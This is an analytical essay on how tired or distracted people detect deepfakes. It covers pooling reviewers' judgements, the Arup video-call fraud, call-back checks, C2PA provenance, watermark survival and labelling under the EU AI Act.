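None of these researchers tested trained people when they were tired, or gave them compressed images. Gray and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about deadlines. Ordinary people took a median of about 1.6 seconds per face without training and 3.0 seconds with it, while super-recognisers took 2.2 and 4.3 seconds. Among the trained ordinary people, those who took longer also had higher sensitivity. A moderator trained to check ears, teeth and earrings may have to skip those checks if a quota allows only two seconds per image.

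Poor image quality could remove the flaws that people have been trained to find. For instance, StyleGAN3 often leaves small oval or diamond-shaped patterns on skin. According to *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, these become clear only when magnified. They would be among the first details to disappear when an app shrinks the file.

Impressions of a whole face should be less affected by a small picture, because a viewer can still judge symmetry or expression from it. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that the Canadian participants also became faster with training. The Australian method therefore seems better suited to hurried people with small screens, though this is an inference that a fairly cheap experiment could check.

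Training probably won't stop lapses, since knowing the signs of a fake doesn't help someone who isn't paying attention. The more suspicious criterion may not last at work either. Up to half the faces in the experiments were fake, but a moderator who sees one fake in a hundred clips will probably drift back towards answering "real". Training on faces may also do little to help a clerk detect fake voices on the telephone, given the conclusion in the title of *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026).

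### What a second opinion adds

Suppose n people judge the same clip and someone averages their evidence. Each person's curves for genuine and fake clips lie d′ apart and have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging keeps the curves the same distance apart but narrows them, because people's chance errors partly cancel out.

How much narrower depends on r, the correlation between any two people's errors. The sum of their evidence has a variance of n + n(n − 1)r, made up of n individual variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of r. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is that figure divided by n², or [1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Dividing the distance d′ by the new standard deviation gives

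d′ (pooled) = d′ × √(n/[1 + (n − 1)r])

The table applies this to people with a d′ of 1.2.

| Number of people | Unrelated errors | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 1.64 | 1.47 |
| 15 | 4.65 | 2.04 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2.19 | 1.70 |

With a neutral criterion, one person would be right 73% of the time, and three people whose errors are unrelated would be right 85% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the three would be right 77% of the time, and even an unlimited number of people would do no better than two whose errors are unrelated. A majority vote does slightly worse than these figures because it ignores how sure each person was.

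Josephs and colleagues tested this with deepfakes in an exploratory analysis, using the majority answer for each video in their five viewing conditions. The table compares the majority with the average individual. The majority's d′ is calculated assuming a neutral criterion.

| Condition | One person correct | Majority correct | d′ of one person | d′ of majority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
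| Baseline | 73% | 84% | 1.20 | 1.99 | 1.7 |
| Two-second clips | 69% | 82% | 0.98 | 1.83 | 1.9 |
| Digit counting | 68% | 80% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 1.8 |
| Degraded video | 63% | 72% | 0.65 | 1.17 | 1.8 |

If about 15 people judged each video, as planned, a ratio of 1.7 implies that their errors correlated at about 0.3. At that correlation, a second person would raise accuracy from 73% to about 77%, and a third person would raise it to about 79%.

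The majority was right on only 72% of the degraded clips, no better than one person with a good picture. Pooling multiplied sensitivity by about as much as it did elsewhere, but the crowd did badly because each member had so little sensitivity to begin with. Part of the problem must also be that compression hides the same flaw from everybody, whereas distracted people miss different things, since no number of viewers can find a flaw that is no longer in the file. However, the ratios do not show that errors became more alike when the picture was bad. An organisation with a blurred clip should therefore try to get the original file before it recruits more reviewers.

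Josephs and colleagues also report that majority votes were 82% accurate when only 20% of clips were fake, and conclude that pooled verdicts hold up better than individual ones. But if the videos in that analysis were also 20% fake, a crowd that always answered "real" would have scored 80%. Pooling also gave only a small advantage under distraction, which lowered accuracy by four percentage points for the majority and five for individuals.

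Because the formula multiplies d′, pooling does nothing for people whose d′ is zero and makes a negative d′ worse. Three of the untrained people who judged StyleGAN3 faces, with a d′ of −0.49 each, would have a pooled d′ of about −0.67 if their errors correlated at 0.3. This may be one reason studies of pooled judgements of synthetic faces have had mixed results. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which pooling helped and another in which it gave typical observers no advantage.

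### Majority, both or either

An organisation must also decide what to do when reviewers disagree. The table shows the options for reviewers who have all become stricter by evening, like the moderator in the first section whose hits fell to 60% and false alarms to 17%. It assumes their errors are unrelated.

| Rule for reporting a clip | Fakes caught | Genuine clips reported |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 17% |
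| Both of two must report it | 36% | 3% |
| Two of three must report it | 65% | 8% |
| Either of two may report it | 84% | 31% |

Three tired reviewers deciding by majority vote would catch 65% of the fakes, fewer than the 73% that one of them caught alone in the morning. They would mistake far fewer genuine clips for fakes, so voting makes them more accurate but doesn't make up for their reluctance to answer "fake". Letting either of two reviewers report a clip does make up for it, but causes more false alarms.

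The "either" rule also works well against lapses. If each reviewer passes 18% of clips unread, and their lapses are unrelated, both reviewers miss only about 3% of clips this way. Two people at the end of the same shift may well lapse together more often, so it makes sense to pair a tired reviewer with a fresh one.

A similar idea has done less well in breast screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the mammogram data from a trial in which the second specialist read some batches in reverse order, so that the two specialists would not both be tired when they read the same woman's mammogram. The trial's main results, published in 2016, showed no increase in cancers found. However, the specialists' detection hardly declined within a session, so there was little for the reversed order to improve. It might help moderators more if their attention declines further.

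Reviewers can also differ in how they judge. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* (2020) describes benefits from averaging the numerical estimates of people who relied on intuition and people who reasoned carefully. The paper is not about fakes, but by the same logic, one reviewer could go by her first impression of a face while another checks it region by region, or one could watch a clip muted while another only listens. If this reduced the correlation between two reviewers from 0.5 to 0.3, their pooled d′ would rise from 1.39 to 1.49. The gain is small, but it takes no extra resources once there are two reviewers.

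### When someone else will check

These calculations assume that people work as carefully in pairs as they do alone. They may not, because each can leave the effort to the other. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment, students heard over an intercom another student apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

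An emergency is very different from a queue of video clips, and there seems to be no experiment on diffusion of responsibility among deepfake reviewers. But a simple calculation can show how much of it would cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose that two moderators each catch 73% of the fakes they watch and wrongly flag 28% of the genuine clips, and that a clip is reported if either one flags it. If each approves about a third of the clips without watching them, expecting the other to check, the pair catches no more fakes than one moderator who watches everything. The pair also reports more of the genuine clips, 34% instead of 28%.

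A team could reduce this risk by sending only some clips to a second reviewer and not telling the first one which. It could also record each reviewer's hits separately, so that reviewers remain accountable for their misses even when a colleague catches the fake. The second reviewer should give a verdict before seeing the first one, because merely confirming a colleague's verdict adds almost no information. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same order for people who check an AI system's advice, since seeing the system's answer first tends to pull theirs towards it.

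Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second human check on AI agents' consequential actions, and say that whoever approves an action should not benefit from it. A developer who wants her web page finished is a poor judge of a risky shortcut. Her colleague has less reason to approve it, but also knows less about the task and may assume she has read the command.

Many companies already require two people to approve a large payment, but often only one of them is in a position to judge whether the request is genuine. When a clerk takes a call from a cloned voice of the finance director, the colleague who countersigns sees only a correctly completed form from a clerk he trusts. He never hears the call, so being well rested and well trained doesn't help him detect the fake voice.

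## Checks that do not rely on looking or listening

In a call-back check, an employee confirms a request through a separate channel that the organisation already knew, such as a phone number in the staff directory. Suppose a clerk prepares a payment after a call that seemed to come from the finance director. The colleague who countersigns it would learn more by phoning the director than by studying the form. She doesn't have to judge whether the first voice was real, so the check works even if the clone was very good. If the director answers and has never heard of the payment, she can refuse it.

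Calling the director back works as a check because a fraudster controls the call he makes but usually not the director's own phone. A poor line or too little sleep lowers the employee's ability to tell real voices from fake ones (her d′), but it doesn't change who answers. She must take the number from the organisation's own records, since a number in the suspicious email would lead back to the fraudster.

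A call-back proves only that the person who answered the known number confirmed the request. It fails if an attacker has altered the directory or redirected the director's calls, or if a forged invoice has already deceived the director. The employee should also read out the amount and the account number, because a director who confirms "the supplier's payment" may have a different account in mind.

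### The Arup video call

In early 2024 the British engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (US$25.6 million, according to Fortune, 2024) to people who impersonated its managers. Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam* reports that the company later confirmed it was the victim.

An Arup employee in Hong Kong suspected phishing when he received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. According to the police account in HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), he dropped his doubts after a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues. He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Dezeen reports that he discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters.

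Everyone else on the call was fake. Police said the fraudsters had made the deepfakes from public YouTube video and audio and recorded them in advance, with no interaction with the victim (HKFP, 2024).

Calling the chief financial officer on a known number at any point before the first transfer would have changed the outcome. The natural time to call was when the employee suspected phishing. The video call seemed to settle his doubts, but it came from the same people as the message. He could have called without breaking the request for secrecy, since the chief financial officer was the person who had supposedly made it.

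His mistake was more reasonable then than it would be now. Suppose a genuine executive would appear on such a call 95% of the time. If one fraudster in 100 could stage a convincing fake meeting, seeing the executive would cut the odds of fraud by about 99%. If 90 in 100 could, it would cut them by about 5%.

Even a call-back after the first of the 15 transfers would have saved about HK$187 million, if the transfers were equal in size.

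### Passphrases and second approvers

A passphrase is a secret that two people agree on in advance, so that one can ask for it when a call seems odd. A correct answer proves that the caller knows the secret. The Arup recordings could not respond to questions, so even "what did we discuss on Monday?" might have exposed them. A fraudster who speaks through a live voice clone can reply, so the check works only if he doesn't know the answer. He might find a pet's name on social media, or he could phone the director first, pose as the clerk and ask for the passphrase.

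People forget passphrases, and a clerk under pressure may accept an excuse such as "I can't remember, I'm in a taxi". The safest response to a forgotten passphrase is to hang up and call back. No published test appears to have measured how often people remember to ask for a passphrase.

A second approver for payments helps if he has evidence that the first person lacked. A real colleague in the Arup meeting might have helped little, because he would have seen the same familiar faces. If the approver makes the call-back himself, he can catch the fraud even when the first person is convinced.

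### What a provenance record proves

A moderator can phone the mayor's office to verify one clip, but not 300 an hour. Software can check files for a provenance record or a watermark at that speed.

A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that describes the file's origin and edits. The main standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or program records this information, computes a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data it covers), and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the hash.

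A valid record shows whose key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. As Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, it does not show that the content is true. A camera could validly sign a photograph of a deepfake playing on a screen. Young and colleagues work at Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition, but they also warn of "reversal" attacks that make genuine media look synthetic, or the reverse. For example, someone could make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that it gets an AI label.

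In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the security of the C2PA specifications and found that they do not achieve their claimed security goals. They advise against relying on the system yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

A missing C2PA record means very little, because hardly any files have one. In mid-2026, a crawler run by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body, found C2PA records in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22% (IPTC, *C2PA content credentials*).

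A watermark is a pattern of small changes to the pixels or sound that software can detect and people normally can't. It can carry a number that identifies the generator or points to a stored provenance record. Finding a watermark is evidence that a particular tool marked the file. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a clip is real, since a fraudster can choose a tool that doesn't add one.

### What survives ordinary handling

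Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) write in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that compression, resizing, screenshots and uploads remove or invalidate signed records. Watermarks last longer because they are part of the picture or sound.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether machine-readable signals in AI-generated files survive uploading to social media. They made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and then downloaded what they could. Fifteen of the files originally contained machine-readable signals. The platforms had stripped most of these, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still find their own companies' signals. This is encouraging for watermarks, but only three of the ten tools had added Google's SynthID watermark, and the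 researchers do not give a survival rate for each type of signal.

| What happens to the file | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to a social network | Usually lost | Google's and OpenAI's signals survived in a small test |
| Compression or resizing | Lost or invalid | Often survives, depending on the method |
| Screenshot | Lost | Often degraded |
| Photograph or recording of a screen | Lost | Often degraded, though some methods are designed for it |

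The highest survival figure is for SynthID watermarks on images, which survive more than 99% of common edits according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of the field. Re-recording is harder to survive. *TIACam* (2026) tested watermarks on screenshots and on photographs of screens and prints, and notes that such conditions often degrade conventional systems. A general survival rate for video filmed from a screen is hard to find.

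These results concern ordinary handling, but an attacker can also try to remove a watermark by adding noise to an image and having a model reconstruct it. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that this removes invisible watermarks made of small pixel changes.

A platform can also look up a fingerprint, a code computed from the content, in a register of known files. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered copies of images, and at least one of the two worked for 69%. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint beyond recognition in 62% of images, so a publisher should compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

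False matches matter as much as lost marks. Detectors for TrustMark, a family of open watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. If 1% of images carried the mark and the detector found them all, between 85% and 94% of its reports would be wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which *SynthID-Image* (2025) used to calibrate detectors in its tests, about 9% would be wrong.

Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking a file for the specific number it should carry. A company can do that with its own press photographs, but a moderator checking a stranger's clip doesn't know which number to expect.

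### Do viewers see the labels?

Platforms can turn these signals into visible labels but do so inconsistently. Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos for an audit in March 2026, six months before the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

| Platform | Labelled in March | Labelled in September |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
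| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | not tested |

Instagram may have improved a lot, but the two audits used different tools and the September samples are tiny. According to IPTC, some misses occurred because Meta's generator marked its images in a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube evidently did not check.

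Labels are less common on the posts that matter most. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts, most of them from searches on subjects such as war and elections. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the researchers identified as deepfakes. So even if platforms never labelled a genuine clip, the lack of a label would lower the odds that a clip is a deepfake by only a third.

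Viewers can easily miss the labels that do exist. Instagram and YouTube put some of them only in the post's description, one or two taps away, where a tired or distracted person is unlikely to look.

People who notice a label may still misread it. In a review of earlier research, Rijsbosch and colleagues report that labels helped people recognise AI content in some studies, but that people were also confused about what the labels mean. Some studies found that labels reduced belief in true claims illustrated with AI material and increased belief in unlabelled misleading AI material. No one appears to have tested how well exhausted viewers notice or understand these labels.

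### What European law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so it now covers old and new systems alike. (The same law also delayed the human-oversight duties for high-risk systems, to the latest dates that the Commission had proposed.)

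Since August, Article 50(4) has also required people and organisations that make deepfakes with AI to visibly disclose that they are AI-generated. The Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover many social media users. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

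The Act sets no minimum survival rate for the marks. A voluntary code of practice calls for providers to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. In IPTC's reading, only C2PA meets the metadata criteria. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged the code adequate in July. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across systems. Until then, a moderator may need a separate tool for each company's watermark.

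One provision in the Commission's guidelines should help distracted audiences. If people are likely to miss the start of a broadcast or recording, a single disclosure there is not enough, and whoever is responsible should repeat it later.

Article 50(4) does not require platforms that only distribute other people's deepfakes to label them. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels among the measures very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but does not strictly require them.

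These duties should make unmarked output from mainstream generators rarer. They will do less against a fraudster who uses a tool that does not comply with the law, and an employee on a live call normally has no file to check.

### When tired people skip the check

A call-back helps only if the employee makes it. Suppose unaided judgement misses 45% of fake requests and staff skip the call-back on 10% of all requests. If staff are equally likely to skip it whether or not they are fooled, and every call-back exposes the fake, then 0.45 × 0.10 = 4.5% of fakes get through.

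The two failures probably tend to occur together, though. A clerk at the end of a long day may be worse at noticing an odd voice and also more inclined to skip a phone call. In the invented figures below, the averages are the same, but both failures become more common with tiredness.

| State of the clerk | Share of requests | Fakes missed by judgement | Call-backs skipped | Fakes that get through |
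|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 40% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Tired | 20% | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Overall | 100% | 45% | 10% | 6% |

The overall success rate of fraud rises by a third, and nearly nine-tenths of the successful frauds happen in the fifth of the work that staff do while tired. A fraudster who learned to ring at those times would succeed 26% of the time. With the same averages, the overall success rate could reach at most 10%, if staff skipped the verification call only on requests that had fooled them.

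A rule to call back "if anything seems wrong" is much weaker, because someone who has been fooled sees no reason to call. All 45% would then get through. The Arup employee did have doubts, but the video call removed them before he sent the money. The rule should therefore depend on facts that persuasion can't change, such as a new bank account or an amount above a fixed limit.

No published figures appear to show how often finance staff follow call-back rules, so the 10% is an assumption. The closest evidence is not reassuring, since many users of AI agents switch off permission prompts or approve actions without close review.

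An organisation can measure its own compliance fairly easily without planting fake requests, because the rule applies to genuine ones too. It can compare its payments with its phone records and count how many went out without a call to the number on file. Telling a 10% skip rate in the morning from a 20% rate in the evening takes about 200 requests in each period, by the formula given earlier for planted test items. The records show only that someone made a call, so a manager would still need to check a few of the calls to see whether the clerk confirmed the account number.

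The payment system can also enforce the step, so that it doesn't depend on a clerk remembering a rule in a handbook. For example, the system can hold every first payment to a new account until a second person confirms it. If only 1% of requests bypassed this hold, regardless of the time of day, 0.45% of fakes would get through under the assumptions above.

The system should require something that only the check can supply, because a tired clerk can tick a box marked "I have called back" without calling. For instance, it could send the amount and account number to the director's registered phone and release the money only when he approves them there. He might start approving these requests without reading them if he received 50 a day, so the firm should reserve them for new accounts and large sums.

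Some payments really are urgent, so a firm will want a way to override the hold. Fraudsters will ask for the override too, so only someone who has not spoken to the caller should grant it, and that person should make the call-back before releasing the money.
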